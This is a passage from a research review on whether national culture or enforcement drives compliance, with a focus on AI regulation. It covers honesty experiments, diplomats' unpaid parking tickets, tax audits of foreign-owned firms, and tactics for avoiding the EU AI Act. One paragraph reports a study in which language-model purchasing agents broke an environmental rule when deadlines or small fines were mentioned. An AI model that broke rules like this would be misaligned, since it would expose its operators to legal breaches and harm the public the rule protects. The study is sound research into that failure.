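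For AI this suggests that a developer with offices in several countries may find that staff believe in its safety policy in some offices and follow it only as a routine in others. How local staff regard headquarters may matter as well as where they are. Researchers have looked for a similar gap between formal adoption and belief in Chinese companies certified under ISO 9000, the international quality standard. But Kostova and Roth's host-country profile combines law, knowledge and values, and ten countries are few for separating the three, so their result is not evidence of culture alone. They also studied a practice that an employer had imposed, and people may respond differently to the risk of losing budget from headquarters than to the risk of a fine from a regulator.

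### Avoision under the AI Act

Companies can also look for a way round a rule. In *Red Teaming AI Policy*, Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025) searched the EU AI Act for openings, as a security tester searches software. They counted a tactic as avoision, which falls between lawful avoidance and illegal evasion, only if it also made economic sense. They cite estimates that compliance may cost as much as €400,000 for some systems and add up to 17% to development costs, so the savings could be large. They sorted the tactics into three tiers, the first covering those that would free a company from the Act altogether.

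In the tier on *scope*, a company might place a person between an AI system's output and the final decision, then argue that the system is not autonomous enough to count as AI under the Act. The risk would remain, because people tend to rely too much on a machine's advice. A court might well reject the argument, since the Act's definition explicitly covers systems that produce recommendations.

The tier on *exemptions* includes "open-washing". The Act excuses open-source models from some duties because they help other researchers and businesses. A company could claim the exemption while restricting the licence or withholding documentation, so outsiders gain little from the release.

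In the tier on *categories*, a company with an AI product for schools might present it as a general-purpose model that is also useful in education, because many educational uses count as high-risk and general-purpose models carry lighter duties. Under the Act, a provider's sales material helps determine what a system is for, so the company would have to stop advertising the product to schools for those uses. The incentive to present it this way is also weaker until the postponed high-risk rules take effect.

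The taxonomy is largely hypothetical, as Yew and colleagues acknowledge. They found little documented avoision of the Act and relied mostly on parallels from other fields. For example, when the EU began to regulate genetically modified crops, seed producers used radiation and chemicals to create plants with similar qualities that fell outside the definition. The researchers also expect that courts may close some of the loopholes. Legal culture could plausibly affect who tries these tactics, because a lawyer used to courts that read statutes literally will think the tactics more likely to succeed than one used to courts that consider a law's purpose. Nobody has yet shown that companies from any particular country use them more.

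### A worked example

A small calculation, with invented figures, shows how far incentives alone can go. Suppose a rule requires a company to test its model for dangerous behaviour and publish a report. The real work costs 10 (in units of €100,000, say). A hollow report costs 2. If the regulator catches the company without proper tests, it pays a fine of 30 and loses customers' trust worth 10, a total of 40. Let *p* be the chance that the regulator catches a company that has published nothing, and *q* the chance that it sees through a hollow report. The expected costs are then:

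- real compliance: 10
- paperwork: 2 + *q* × 40
- evasion: *p* × 40

A company that cares only about money picks the lowest figure.

| Inspection | Real compliance | Paperwork | Evasion | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officials notice missing reports but seldom test their content (*p* = 0.5, *q* = 0.1) | 10 | 6 | 20 | Paperwork |
| Officials often test the content (*p* = 0.5, *q* = 0.3) | 10 | 14 | 20 | Real compliance |
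| Officials hardly check at all (*p* = 0.05, *q* = 0.01) | 10 | 2.4 | 2 | Evasion |

Paperwork is cheaper than real work whenever *q* is below 0.2. A regulator who raises *q* from 0.1 to 0.19 would see no improvement from this company, but raising it slightly further, past 0.2, would make the company switch to real work. Two countries with *q* at 0.19 and 0.21 could therefore appear to have opposite compliance cultures. Costs vary between real companies, so the change across a whole industry would be more gradual.

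In Edelman's account, *q* can fall over time as judges get used to accepting a company's structures as proof. The calculation counts the required tests as real compliance whether or not they make the model safer, so it does not capture means–ends decoupling.

Vague rules can lead companies to overcomply. Suppose honest work costs 10, but there is a 20% chance that the regulator will judge it too little and impose the full loss of 40. The expected cost is then 10 + 0.2 × 40 = 18. If spending 14 cuts that chance to 2%, the expected cost falls to 14 + 0.02 × 40 = 14.8, so the company does more than the rule was meant to require. This holds only if hollow reports are fairly likely to be caught. With *q* at 0.3, paperwork still has an expected cost of 14 and is again the cheapest choice. Vague rules can therefore lead to either overcompliance or empty paperwork, depending on how closely officials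 read the reports.

The same calculation applies to avoision and exit. In the second row of the table, suppose a company can escape the rule by restructuring its product for 5, with a 10% chance that a court rejects the manoeuvre and the company bears the full loss. The expected cost is 9, less than the 10 for the real work. If no such manoeuvre is available, a company that earns less than 10 from the market will do better to leave it. A small company without specialist staff that must pay 16 for the real work will choose the hollow report at 14, while a larger rival complies. Managers with identical values can therefore choose any of these responses.

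Values can still change the outcome. In the first row, paperwork costs 6. If managers' shame at publishing a hollow report adds a cost of 5, paperwork costs 11 and the company does the real work for 10. The regulator could have achieved the same result by raising the detection rate *q* from 0.1 to 0.225. Norms of this strength do not replace inspection entirely. In the third row, even if managers would be equally ashamed to publish nothing, evasion costs 7 and paperwork 7.4, both still less than the real work.

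Managers rarely know *p* and *q*, so culture can also affect their estimates. A manager trained where officials never opened a report may assume that *q* is 0.1 in a country where it is 0.3, and publish a hollow report that a better-informed manager would not risk. This mistake should fade as the company and its rivals deal with the new inspectors, but a difference that comes from shame should last longer.

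## Controlled experiments on honesty and rule-following across countries

The same fine will produce different conduct in two countries if managers in one feel more shame about filing a report with no substance. Economists have looked for such differences by giving people in many countries the same opportunity to cheat, usually for small sums and with little or no risk of being caught. These experiments show how people from different cultures behave under the same enforcement, which ordinary comparisons between countries do not. But most participants were students or members of the public, and none had a safety rule to follow.

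### Counting lies that nobody can see

Gächter and Schulz, in *Intrinsic Honesty and the Prevalence of Rule Violations across Societies* (2016), tested 2,568 students in 23 countries. Each student sat in a cubicle, rolled a die twice in a cup and reported the first roll. A report of 1 to 5 paid that many units of money, and a 6 paid nothing. The unit had similar purchasing power in every country, and the students knew that nobody could check their reports.

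Researchers cannot prove from a single report that a student lied, but they know how honest reports from a large group should be distributed by chance. The table shows the expected results if everyone is honest, if everyone reports the better of the two rolls, and if everyone claims the maximum. Reporting the better roll is a mild violation because the student did see that number, and some psychologists think this lets people cheat while still regarding themselves as honest.

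| Reported roll | Payment | Everyone honest | Better of two rolls | Everyone takes the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 16.7% | 2.8% | 0% |
| 1 | 1 | 16.7% | 8.3% | 0% |
| 2 | 2 | 16.7% | 13.9% | 0% |
| 3 | 3 | 16.7% | 19.4% | 0% |
| 4 | 4 | 16.7% | 25.0% | 0% |
| 5 | 5 | 16.7% | 30.6% | 100% |
| **Average payment** | | **2.5** | **3.47** | **5** |

The same logic gives rough estimates of how many people are honest and how many cheat outright, meaning they report a 5 whatever they roll. Suppose 600 people take part, 48 report a 6 and 180 report a 5. Nobody gains by falsely reporting a 6, so those 48 are presumably honest. Honest people roll a 6 one time in six, so the group should contain about 48 × 6 = 288 of them, or 48%. Chance alone would produce 100 reports of 5, so there are 80 extra. Outright cheats will roll a real 5 one time in six, so the researchers multiply the 80 by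 6/5, which gives 96 people, or 16%. The actual averages across the 23 countries were 48.9% honest and 16.2% outright cheats.

These estimates can mislead. If all 600 people reported the better of their two rolls, the formulas would yield 100 fully honest people and 100 outright cheats, although the group contained neither.

Gächter and Schulz compared the reports with an index of rule violations in each country, which combines corruption, the size of the shadow economy and the fairness of politics. They used figures from 2003, when the students were children and could hardly have influenced them. Students from the 14 countries with less rule-breaking than the world average claimed 3.17 units on average, and those from the other nine claimed 3.53. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is only a seventh of the distance between complete honesty and complete cheating. The estimated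 share of outright cheats ranged from 0.3% to 38.3% across countries and was unrelated to the index. Countries with more rule-breaking had fewer fully honest students and more who bent the rule.

The index, together with the students' attitudes and backgrounds, explained only about 2% of the variation in individual claims, but most of that variation is chance in the die rolls, which no theory could explain. The slope is more informative because it shows the size of the effect. Moving from Austria's score, the lowest in the sample, to Georgia's, the highest, raises the expected claim by about 0.6 units, or nearly a quarter of the distance from honest to maximum claims.

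No inspector checked on the students, so the differences between them came from outside the experiment. The cause need not have been culture in a narrow sense. In the sample, countries with more rule-breaking also tended to have weaker limits on their governments and less individualist values, and the two links were about equally strong. Gächter and Schulz think institutions and values have shaped each other over generations.

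### Does the ranking depend on the test?

Hugh-Jones (2016), in *Honesty, beliefs about honesty, and economic growth in 15 countries*, recruited about 1,500 people from online market-research panels to avoid relying on university students, who are an unusual group. He thought student samples might better reflect the morals of a country's elite, and panels those of ordinary people. AI companies hire mostly graduates, so students may be the closer match for their staff.

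He gave everyone two tests. In one, participants flipped a coin at home and earned $3 or $5 if they reported heads. If 62% of a group report heads, the estimated share of liars among those who flipped tails is 2 × 62 − 100 = 24%. In the other, they took a music quiz with the same prize for a perfect score, after promising not to look up the answers. Some questions were almost impossible to answer correctly without cheating. When 144 students took the quiz under supervision, only two knew the year of Debussy's birth.

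People who did suspiciously well in the quiz also reported more heads, so both tests seem to measure something real about individuals. Across the 15 countries, however, the correlation between the two tests was weak (0.25) and could easily be due to chance. Estimated lying about the coin ranged from 3.4% in Britain to 70% in China, and the four Asian countries had the highest rates. But Japan, one of those four, had the lowest quiz scores and so apparently the least cheating. Hugh-Jones suggested that Japanese participants may have seen the coin flip as gambling, most of which is illegal in Japan, and felt less bound to be honest about it. With about 100 people per country, each lying estimate has a margin of error of roughly 20 percentage points.

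Earlier experiments found smaller differences. In one, students in 16 countries could win a chocolate by reporting that a coin landed heads, and reports barely differed between countries. Hugh-Jones thought the small prizes might explain the similarity, though in his own data people offered $5 lied no more than people offered $3.

He also asked participants to guess what percentage of people in another country, or in their own, had reported heads. Their guesses were unrelated to the results, and fewer than one in four came within ten percentage points of the actual figure, even with a $2 reward for accuracy. People who had reported heads themselves expected more others to do so, and people were too pessimistic about their compatriots. Executives and officials who speak confidently about which countries take rules seriously may be guessing just as poorly.

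### Swedes, Italians and the British in the same tax game

Reporting a die roll hardly resembles a legal duty. In *Are Some Countries More Honest than Others?*, Andrighetto, Zhang and colleagues (2016) argued that people apply their country's norms only when a situation calls them to mind, so they used the language of tax throughout their experiment. In five cities, 327 people in Sweden and 311 in Italy earned money by copying strings of letters and numbers, then declared their income under eight different sets of tax rules. Everyone faced a 5% chance of an audit, with a fine of twice any unpaid tax. Evading 30 units of tax carried an expected fine of only 3, so a purely selfish person would have declared nothing. On average, participants declared 64.9% of their income.

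Swedes declared 66.6% of their income and Italians 63.1%, a difference that could easily be chance. But the two groups cheated in different ways. About 26% of Swedes declared everything in all eight rounds, against 15% of Italians. Slightly more Swedes than Italians declared nothing (9% against 5%), though this difference is less certain. The remaining 80% of Italians and 65% of Swedes fell in between. Andrighetto and colleagues called this fudging. They thought it was harder to control than open cheating, because people can excuse small lies to themselves and onlookers hesitate to object.

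If companies behaved like the participants in these experiments, two countries could have the same average compliance with an AI rule for different reasons. In one, a few companies might ignore the rule while the rest followed it fully, and in the other, most might break it in minor ways. Fining the worst offenders would help more in the first country.

*"Willing to Pay?" Tax Compliance in Britain and Italy* describes a similar experiment in which Italians declared a larger share of their income than the British under every set of rules. The researchers concluded that cultural values cannot explain the large differences in tax evasion between countries. A game with modest sums and unusually clear rules is limited evidence for such a broad conclusion. Still, Italy scores worse than Britain and Sweden on Gächter and Schulz's index, so their result would predict more cheating by Italians. The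 tax games suggest that audits and public services in Italy explain more of its tax evasion than Italians' character does.

### Lost wallets

In *Civic honesty around the globe* (2019), Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues tested people who did not know they were in an experiment. Assistants took 17,303 wallets to banks, museums, post offices, hotels, police stations and similar places in 355 cities across 40 countries. They told an employee at the counter that they had found the wallet in the street, then left. Each wallet was a transparent card case containing a key, a shopping list and business cards with the owner's email address. Some also held $13.45 in local currency, adjusted for purchasing power. The researchers counted a wallet as reported if someone emailed the owner within 100 days.

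Employees reported 40% of the wallets without money and 51% of those with it, and money raised the rate in 38 of 40 countries. In the United States, Britain and Poland, the researchers also tested wallets containing $94.15. In those countries, employees reported 46% of wallets with no money, 61% with the small sum and 72% with the large one. Security cameras and bystanders did not explain the pattern, so fear of getting caught was probably not the reason. Survey respondents said keeping a fuller wallet would feel more like stealing. Shame can therefore grow with the gain from cheating, whereas simple calculations of the cost of compliance treat shame as fixed.

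Reporting rates ranged from 14% to 76% between countries, and national income explained little of this variation. The psychologist Shaul Shalvi, who wrote a commentary on the experiment, told Scientific American that it measured behaviour people might encounter in real life. It is more doubtful whether sending an email is a fair sign of honesty everywhere, a question Huynh, Wang and Rieger (2020) raised in *How does the email matter to the civic honesty?*

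China came last in the lost-wallet test, and a team from 14 Chinese universities repeated it at 500 sites in ten cities. According to NetEase's *中国人诚信度排名垫底?* ("Do the Chinese rank last for honesty?"), only 27.4% of the owners received an email, but the team got back 77.8% of the wallets. The team argued that people in collectivist cultures, which stress duties to the group, show honesty by keeping a wallet safe until the owner returns. In support, it reported that staff kept more wallets safe in provinces with more rice farming, which some psychologists associate with collectivism.

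Three of the original researchers, Tannenbaum, Maréchal and Cohn, replied in *Additional Details for "A Closer Look at Civic Honesty in Collectivist Cultures"* and traced the rice result to a statistical error. The Chinese team's model already contained a separate term for each city, so the rice figure could add no independent information. Changing the baseline city could turn the estimated effect of rice from strongly positive to strongly negative. Once they removed the city terms, none of 4,400 versions of the model showed a significant link. They also found that 88% of the wallets came back complete when staff had emailed the owner, against 64% when staff had not, and concluded that an email may be the better sign of honesty. The statistician Andrew Gelman, in *A bizarre failure in the review process at PNAS* (2024), agreed about the error.

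The correction does not change the gap between 27.4% and 77.8%, so measuring honesty by email clearly misses many people who kept a wallet safe. But the Chinese team went back for wallets only in China. Staff in other countries would probably also hand over more wallets if someone came to ask for them, so the result cannot show where China belongs in the ranking. The *Civic honesty around the globe* entry in FORRT's replication archive lists this as the only repeat of the experiment and calls its outcome mixed. *Randomized studies in China show that studying and promoting civic honesty needs to consider local norms* (2025) continues the debate about how to measure honesty in China.

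A regulator that counts only one form of response, such as a published document, could make the same mistake and rank countries by how common that form is. A company that fixed a fault and told its customers by telephone would look negligent.

### Managers and AI agents

Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and colleagues ran an experiment much closer to AI regulation. In an online survey, they gave randomly chosen groups of managers in the United States information about possible AI rules, then asked about their views and plans. Managers who had read about regulation attached more importance to safety, privacy, bias and transparency. They were also less inclined to adopt AI, and planned to spend more on AI strategy and less on training staff or buying software. The experiment covered only one country and recorded intentions rather than conduct. Intentions may not predict conduct, since Hugh-Jones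 found that participants' answers to a questionnaire on moral integrity had almost no connection with whether they cheated. A cross-national version would have to give managers in several countries the same information and then observe what they did.

Companies may also hand compliance work to AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (August 2026), Okamoto, Erol and Erol set up twelve language models as a company's purchasing assistant and told them of an environmental regulation on large purchases. Suppliers with the required certificate cost nearly twice as much as the others. Across different wordings and fines, the models chose a certified supplier in between 43.5% and 89.5% of cases. Mentioning a small, unlikely fine could reduce compliance. With a firmly worded rule, Google's Gemini 3 Flash fell from 100% compliance to 34% when the prompt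 included such a fine. With more neutral wording and the same fine, an urgent deadline reduced every model's compliance to 9% or lower. Instructions to obey the law regardless of what users asked helped, but only one model recovered fully from the effect of the deadline. The experiment does not test national culture, but it suggests that a company with conscientious staff could still break a rule because of the software it chose and the instructions it wrote.

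### From honest people to honest companies

Some AI safety duties resemble the die roll, because only an insider sees the result. An engineer who watches a model fail a safety test can record the failure or rerun the test until the model passes. Individual honesty should matter most in such cases, and it seems to carry over somewhat from one situation to another. In *Rule Following Mitigates Collaborative Cheating and Facilitates the Spreading of Honesty Within Groups*, 65 people had the chance to follow a costly rule, then rolled a die about a week later. Those who had followed the rule more closely reported lower rolls, though the correlation was modest (−0.29). Researchers can detect lying about die rolls by comparing a group's reports with what chance predicts, but regulators cannot do the same for AI models because nobody knows how many failures an honest developer should report.

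Companies also change how individuals behave. Gächter and Schulz cite two experiments on this. Ori Weisel and Shaul Shalvi found that pairs of people lied a great deal when they were paid for reporting matching die rolls. Alain Cohn, Ernst Fehr and Michel Maréchal found that employees of a large bank cheated more on coin flips after answering questions about their jobs. A later study of bankers in other regions did not find this effect, so it may not hold for banks in general.

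Hugh-Jones argues in *National culture matters more than corporate culture* that the country matters more than the company. His 15-country experiment cannot establish this, because people took part as private individuals and he did not compare employers. His essay also mentions Volkswagen, whose engineers programmed diesel cars to cheat emissions tests, although Germany has one of the lowest rule-breaking scores in Gächter and Schulz's sample.

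A risk assessment may be hollow even when nobody involved is dishonest. Some of the multinationals that Crilly and colleagues studied failed to carry out their policies because their managers disagreed about what the policies meant. A lawyer who fills in a form with whatever the engineers send is telling the truth as far as she knows. National differences in individual honesty could affect how often employees falsify a result or speak up about one, but they give little reason to expect companies from a particular country to organise their safety work well. The experiments also involved small sums, with no career or product launch at stake. Diplomats' unpaid parking tickets are a better guide to whether people keep habits from home when they live abroad and the rule and penalty are real.

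## Natural experiments: one rule, people and firms from different countries

In a natural experiment, law or history rather than a researcher separates causes that normally occur together. The natural experiments useful for studying compliance culture put people or companies from many countries under the same rule. They supply combinations of norms and inspection, such as strong norms with weak inspection, that a comparison of two countries lacks. They also involve duties people have at work, unlike experiments that ask people to report a die roll.

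These comparisons are easier to interpret when one authority enforces the rule for everyone. One city polices every diplomat's parking, and one agency, the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS), decides which companies' federal tax returns to audit, so differences by country of origin in parking and tax compliance are hard to attribute to enforcement. European securities law and international accounting standards give many countries the same text but leave each country to enforce it, so research on those rules is better evidence about differences in enforcement than about managers' habits.

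### Parking tickets in Manhattan

United Nations diplomats have immunity from prosecution in the United States. Until late 2002, New York could ticket a diplomat's car but had no way to collect the fine. Diplomats left more than 150,000 tickets unpaid between November 1997 and the end of 2002, owing over $18 million. In *Corruption, Norms, and Legal Enforcement*, Fisman and Miguel (2007) used these tickets to see how officials from 149 countries behaved when a rule was clear and breaking it carried no penalty. Almost nine in ten missions were within a mile of the UN complex, so the diplomats faced a similar parking shortage.

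The average Kuwaiti diplomat left 249 parking tickets a year unpaid, the average Egyptian 141 and the average Bulgarian 119. The averages were much lower for Italy (15), China (10), France (6) and Germany (1), and diplomats from Sweden, Norway, Japan and Canada left none unpaid. If only penalties mattered, diplomats from every country would have parked wherever they liked.

Fisman and Miguel compared the tickets with an index of corruption in each home country, based on surveys of experts and investors. For missions of the same size, each additional point on the index (one standard deviation) multiplied the expected number of unpaid tickets by about 1.6. Nigeria scores 3.36 points higher than Norway, so the model predicts about five times as many unpaid tickets for Nigeria (1.6 to the power of 3.36).

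The pattern held after the researchers controlled for national income, officials' salaries and the number of cars at each mission, so poverty does not explain it. Work pressure does not explain it either, because the same pattern appeared in tickets issued between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. more than five blocks from the UN. Diplomats from more corrupt countries were also more likely to block fire hydrants.

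The corruption index poorly predicts any single mission's unpaid tickets, though. The raw correlation between corruption and tickets per diplomat was only about 0.18. Kuwait had the most unpaid tickets per diplomat but a better than average corruption score, Colombia and Ecuador had none despite poor scores, and Chad's place in the top three was based on two diplomats.

In October 2002 the US State Department let New York City remove the diplomatic plates from cars with three or more unpaid tickets, and the city penalized 30 countries as a warning to others. Unpaid tickets fell by more than 98%. The average country had accumulated 978 in the five years before the change, compared with 11 in the three years after. Egypt's annual rate per diplomat fell from 141 to 0.33, and Kuwait's from 249 to 0.15.

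So norms travelled with the diplomats, and enforcement swamped them. It did not erase them, however, because the proportional link between corruption and tickets was about the same before and after the crackdown. Two missions whose diplomats had left 50 and 10 tickets a year would, on these estimates, leave about 0.6 and 0.12. Home-country corruption still predicted who would break the rule, but hardly anyone did. (The margin of error is wide enough that the link could have become a good deal stronger or weaker.)

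Diplomats also left more tickets unpaid the longer they stayed in New York. The proportional increase was fastest among those from the least corrupt countries, though from a very low base, and almost all of it came before the crackdown. Fisman and Miguel concluded that living without penalties had partly worn down the habits that diplomats from these countries brought from home. The difference between countries was no longer statistically significant when they compared each diplomat only with himself or herself, so it is suggestive at best. If it is real, a regulator that leaves a rule unenforced for a long time will lose some of the goodwill it started with.

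Diplomats may have obeyed parking rules because they feared trouble at home rather than because they thought illegal parking was wrong. But a search of 504 European news outlets found only 25 stories on the subject, most of them about the general problem, and a former city official recalled that missions rarely punished anyone. Fisman and Miguel accept that this evidence does not settle the question. The distinction may not matter much for a company, since an engineer who expects her head office to be angry about a falsified test will behave much like one who would be ashamed of falsifying it.

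Feelings towards the host country may also play a part. Diplomats from countries that received American economic aid left about half as many tickets unpaid, other things being equal. *Cultures of Corruption* (Fisman and Miguel 2006), an earlier version of the 2007 paper, also reported as a main result that officials from countries with unfavourable views of the United States committed more violations. Fisman and Miguel played this down in 2007 because it rested on 42 countries and did not hold under their preferred statistical method.

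Albergaria and Fávero (2017), in *Narrow Replication of Fisman and Miguel's (2007a) ‘Corruption, Norms, and Legal Enforcement’*, reanalysed the data with a model designed for counts that contain many zeros, and confirmed the original findings. They also argued that the zeros may need a separate explanation. Turkey and Norway both had no unpaid tickets, but Turkey's diplomats got many tickets and paid them promptly, while Norway's parked carefully. Fisman and Miguel's result holds when they add paid tickets to the count. FORRT's replication archive lists no other reanalysis in its entry for *Corruption, Norms, and Legal Enforcement*, and nobody has repeated the test on a different group of diplomats.

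### Foreign-owned companies and American tax

A diplomat decides alone where to park, but a company's tax return passes through accountants, managers and perhaps a board. In *Importing Corruption Culture from Overseas*, DeBacker, Heim and Tran (2011, revised version published in 2015) asked whether norms from the owner's home country still affect the return. They used 25,541 confidential IRS audits from 1996 to 2007 of companies in the United States that had a foreign owner with a stake of at least 25% in at least one of those years. All of these companies were subject to the same tax law and the same agency.

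The researchers measured evasion by the extra tax that auditors recommended, as a share of the company's revenue. This measure is imperfect because it includes honest disagreements and ignores later appeals. Auditors found that 43% of the companies owed more, by an average of $208,000, and that 16% had overpaid. For corruption, the researchers used Transparency International's ten-point index, reversed so that higher scores mean more corruption. The IRS audits returns that look suspicious, which could distort the comparison, but the researchers could control for the score it uses to pick them.

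For a company of average size (revenue of $20 million and assets of $50 million), having an owner from a country as corrupt as Nigeria rather than one from Sweden was associated with a tax shortfall that was $64,371 larger. That difference is about 8% of the average tax bill among companies that underpaid. When the researchers divided the companies into four equal groups by assets, they found that the link depended heavily on size.

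| Companies by assets | Change in tax shortfall per extra point of corruption (% of revenue) | Distinguishable from zero? |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest quarter | +0.19 | Yes |
| Second quarter | +0.12 | Yes |
| Third quarter | +0.01 | No |
| Largest quarter | −0.11 | Yes |

The model behind these figures treats overpayments as zero, so the figures' direction and relative size are more informative than their exact values. When the researchers let the effect vary smoothly with firm size, it disappeared at about $102 million in assets. At $5 million, firms with an owner from a country as corrupt as Iraq had a shortfall larger by 1.43% of revenue than firms with an owner from a country like Singapore.

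DeBacker and colleagues think that the owner of a small company prepares the tax return or pressures whoever does, while a large company leaves it to a tax department that the owner's norms hardly affect, but they could not see who made the decisions. The slight reversal among the largest companies may mean that owners who expect an audit become more careful. Publicly traded companies showed no significant effect either, but that estimate is based on only 3,093 audits and is very imprecise.

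The headline comparison of Nigeria and Sweden needs some caution. When the researchers split the sample, they found the link among owners from the OECD's mostly rich countries, who accounted for nine-tenths of the audits, but not in the 2,461 audits of companies with other owners. The evidence is therefore mostly about differences between fairly prosperous countries. The tax form also records only the immediate owner, so a business that a Brazilian family holds through a Swiss company counts as Swiss. In the simplest version of the model, all the factors together, including size and industry, explained about 3% of the variation between audits, so an inspector could infer very little about a particular company from its owner's nationality alone.

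Enforcement tightened during these years. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 raised penalties for public companies. From 2004, a new form, Schedule M-3, required companies with more than $10 million in assets to explain in detail any difference between the profits they reported to investors and to the IRS. DeBacker and colleagues found that both measures reduced shortfalls, but less so when the owner came from a more corrupt country. They estimate that Schedule M-3 cut the shortfall by 0.29% of revenue for the average OECD owner and by only 0.05% for the average owner from elsewhere. Their estimates for Sarbanes-Oxley are harder to believe, because they imply no reduction even for the average OECD owner.

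More frequent audits also reduced shortfalls, but it was less clear that the owner's origin affected the size of the reduction. On one of the researchers' two measures of the audit rate, the reduction for the average non-OECD owner was about 40% as large as for the average OECD owner, and on the other it was about 70% as large. The difference was at best borderline statistically significant. The researchers regard all these findings on enforcement as tentative.

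They also noted that the diplomats, by contrast, had responded to the crackdown wherever they came from, and suggested that organisations react to enforcement differently from individuals. The kind of enforcement could also explain the contrast. An officer who writes a parking ticket has already found the breach, so once the city could take a car's plates, the penalty was almost certain. A new tax form only raises the chance that an auditor will notice something, and it works only if the company fills it in honestly. In the cost model of the management research, the parking crackdown pushes the chance of detection close to 1, where shame hardly affects the decision. The tax form may raise it from 0.1 to 0.2, where shame can still determine whether a company complies.

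### Two securities directives and many starting dates

European Union directives require each member state to write certain rules into its own law by a deadline, and countries rarely do so on the same day. *Capital-Market Effects of Securities Regulation* (Christensen, Hail and Leuz, 2014) uses these differences in timing to study how two directives affected market liquidity, which is how cheaply and easily investors can trade shares. One directive targeted market abuse such as insider trading, and the other covered what listed companies must disclose. Dealers protect themselves by widening the gap between buying and selling prices when they fear that the other side knows something they do not, so falling trading costs are a sign that a rule has changed conduct and not only paperwork.

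The method, called *staggered adoption*, compares a country that has just adopted a rule with countries whose rules did not change at that time. In this invented example, the figures are the cost in euros of trading €1,000 of shares.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| North (rule starts in year 2) | 10 | 9 | 7 |
| South (rule starts in year 3) | 14 | 15 | 11 |

Markets everywhere were nervous in year 2 and calm in year 3, so each country's change in cost reflects both the rule and the market. Subtracting the other country's change removes whatever affected both countries at once. In year 2, North adopted the rule and its cost fell by 1, while South's rose by 1 without the rule, so the rule saved 2. In year 3, South adopted the rule and its cost fell by 4, while North's fell by 2 with no new rule, so the rule again saved 2. Without the subtraction, the rule would seem to save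 1 in North and 4 in South.

It can also show that a rule works better in one place than in another. If South's regulator had barely enforced the rule, South's cost in year 3 might have been 12.5. South's cost would then have fallen by 2.5, compared with 2 in North, so the rule would have saved only 0.5 in South.

The method assumes that countries did not time their laws to suit the state of their markets. Christensen, Hail and Leuz argue that the dates depended on factors such as national legislative procedure, which is plausible. The method has another weakness, which the economist Andrew Goodman-Bacon set out formally in 2021, after they had published. Suppose the rule becomes more effective in North over time, so that North's cost in year 3 is 6 rather than 7. South's cost would then fall by 4 and North's by 3, suggesting a saving of 1, half the true figure. If countries with weaker regulators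 also tended to adopt late, this flaw would exaggerate the difference between them and the rest.

Liquidity rose when the directives took effect, and it rose more in countries that implemented them strictly and had a tradition of rigorous securities regulation. Christensen and colleagues concluded that countries diverged more once their rules were harmonised.

Leuz (2011), in a summary also titled *Capital-Market Effects of Securities Regulation*, described how this worked in an earlier version of the study. Stricter implementation helped mainly in countries that already had good regulation and relatively well-staffed regulators. He offered two explanations. Whatever had kept regulation weak elsewhere, such as a lack of money or political will, was probably still there when the new rules arrived. The new rules may also have needed older ones to build on. Companies' cost of raising capital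 fell as well, though that result was less robust. He added that the study had not counted the costs of regulation, so it could not show that countries with weaker regulation were acting against their own interests.

The study provides little evidence about compliance culture itself. Companies in each country dealt mainly with their own regulator, so a reluctant company and an understaffed regulator would affect share prices in the same way. The study does show that a common legal text is not enough to ensure the same result, even among neighbouring countries with a shared court and deadline. National authorities will likewise enforce most of the EU's high-risk AI rules.

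### Changing the accounts or only the label

Accounting lets us see box-ticking company by company. International Financial Reporting Standards (IFRS) are a common set of accounting rules. Some companies adopted them by choice during the 1990s and early 2000s, and the EU made them compulsory for listed groups from 2005. The rules leave much to managers' judgement, such as when to record a loss that has not happened yet, so two companies can both truthfully say they follow IFRS while one tells investors far more than the other.

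In *Adopting a Label* (2013), the accounting researchers Holger Daske, Luzi Hail, Christian Leuz and Rodrigo Verdi tried to separate companies that had changed their reporting from those that had changed little besides the name of the standard. They measured changes around the switch in each company's incentive to report openly, its reporting behaviour and the outside scrutiny it faced. They judged incentives by factors such as the company's size, need for finance and international business, behaviour by how far its profits departed from its cash flows, and scrutiny by how many analysts followed it. They classed companies with larger improvements as "serious" adopters and the others as "label" adopters.

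On average, voluntary adoption often made no difference to liquidity or the cost of capital. But serious adopters gained liquidity and could raise money more cheaply, while label adopters saw neither benefit. The researchers found a similar split when adoption became compulsory.

Daske and colleagues divided companies around the middle, so their method cannot show how common label adoption is. It also does not establish what caused the gains. A company's shares might trade more easily because it attracts more analysts, whatever accounting standard it uses, and they warn against crediting the standards alone. Their results fit an explanation based on market interest better than one based on nationality, since a company that wants foreign investors has a reason to make its accounts informative. They were not testing national culture, but companies from the same country fell into both groups.

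*Mandatory IFRS Reporting and Changes in Enforcement* (2013), by the same three economists who studied the securities directives, reported that compulsory IFRS brought gains in five European countries that had strengthened their supervision of company accounts at about the same time, but little benefit elsewhere, even in countries with strong legal systems. Companies that faced stricter supervision without switching to IFRS gained about as much as those that experienced both changes. Leuz and Wysocki's review of this literature, *The economics of disclosure and financial reporting regulation*, likewise attributes much of the variation in the effects of IFRS to enforcement, audit quality and local institutions.

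### How large is the cultural effect?

The parking data allow the most direct comparison between the effects of home-country corruption and enforcement. Unpaid tickets were about five times higher at Nigeria's level of corruption than at Norway's, a difference that covers most of the range in the sample. Introducing a real penalty cut unpaid tickets by a factor of about 80. Enforcement went from none to near certain, so a modest tightening would presumably have done less, but the gap between the two effects is too large for that to reverse their ranking.

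In tax the two effects were closer in size. For a company with $10 million in assets, roughly the smallest that Schedule M-3 covered, DeBacker and colleagues' estimates put the shortfall before the new form about 0.14% of revenue higher under an average non-OECD owner than under an average OECD owner. The form cut the shortfall under the OECD owner by 0.29% of revenue but barely changed it under the other owner, so the gap grew to about 0.38%.

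Tighter rules also widened the differences between European securities markets, while the New York crackdown shrank the differences between missions to a fraction of a parking ticket a year. Near-certain penalties may well make people from different countries behave alike, while measures that rely on companies' own reports or on inconsistent inspectors help most where compliance was already good. This is an inference from three quite different settings, and no one has tested it directly.

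The tax study is the closest match to the situation of an AI company under a foreign regulator. It covers companies rather than individuals, a single authority polices all of them, and auditors check the contents of returns as well as whether they were filed. Many makers of large AI models have assets far above $102 million, the point at which the owner's home country stopped mattering in the study. This suggests that culture would affect compliance mainly at start-ups whose founders fill in the forms themselves.

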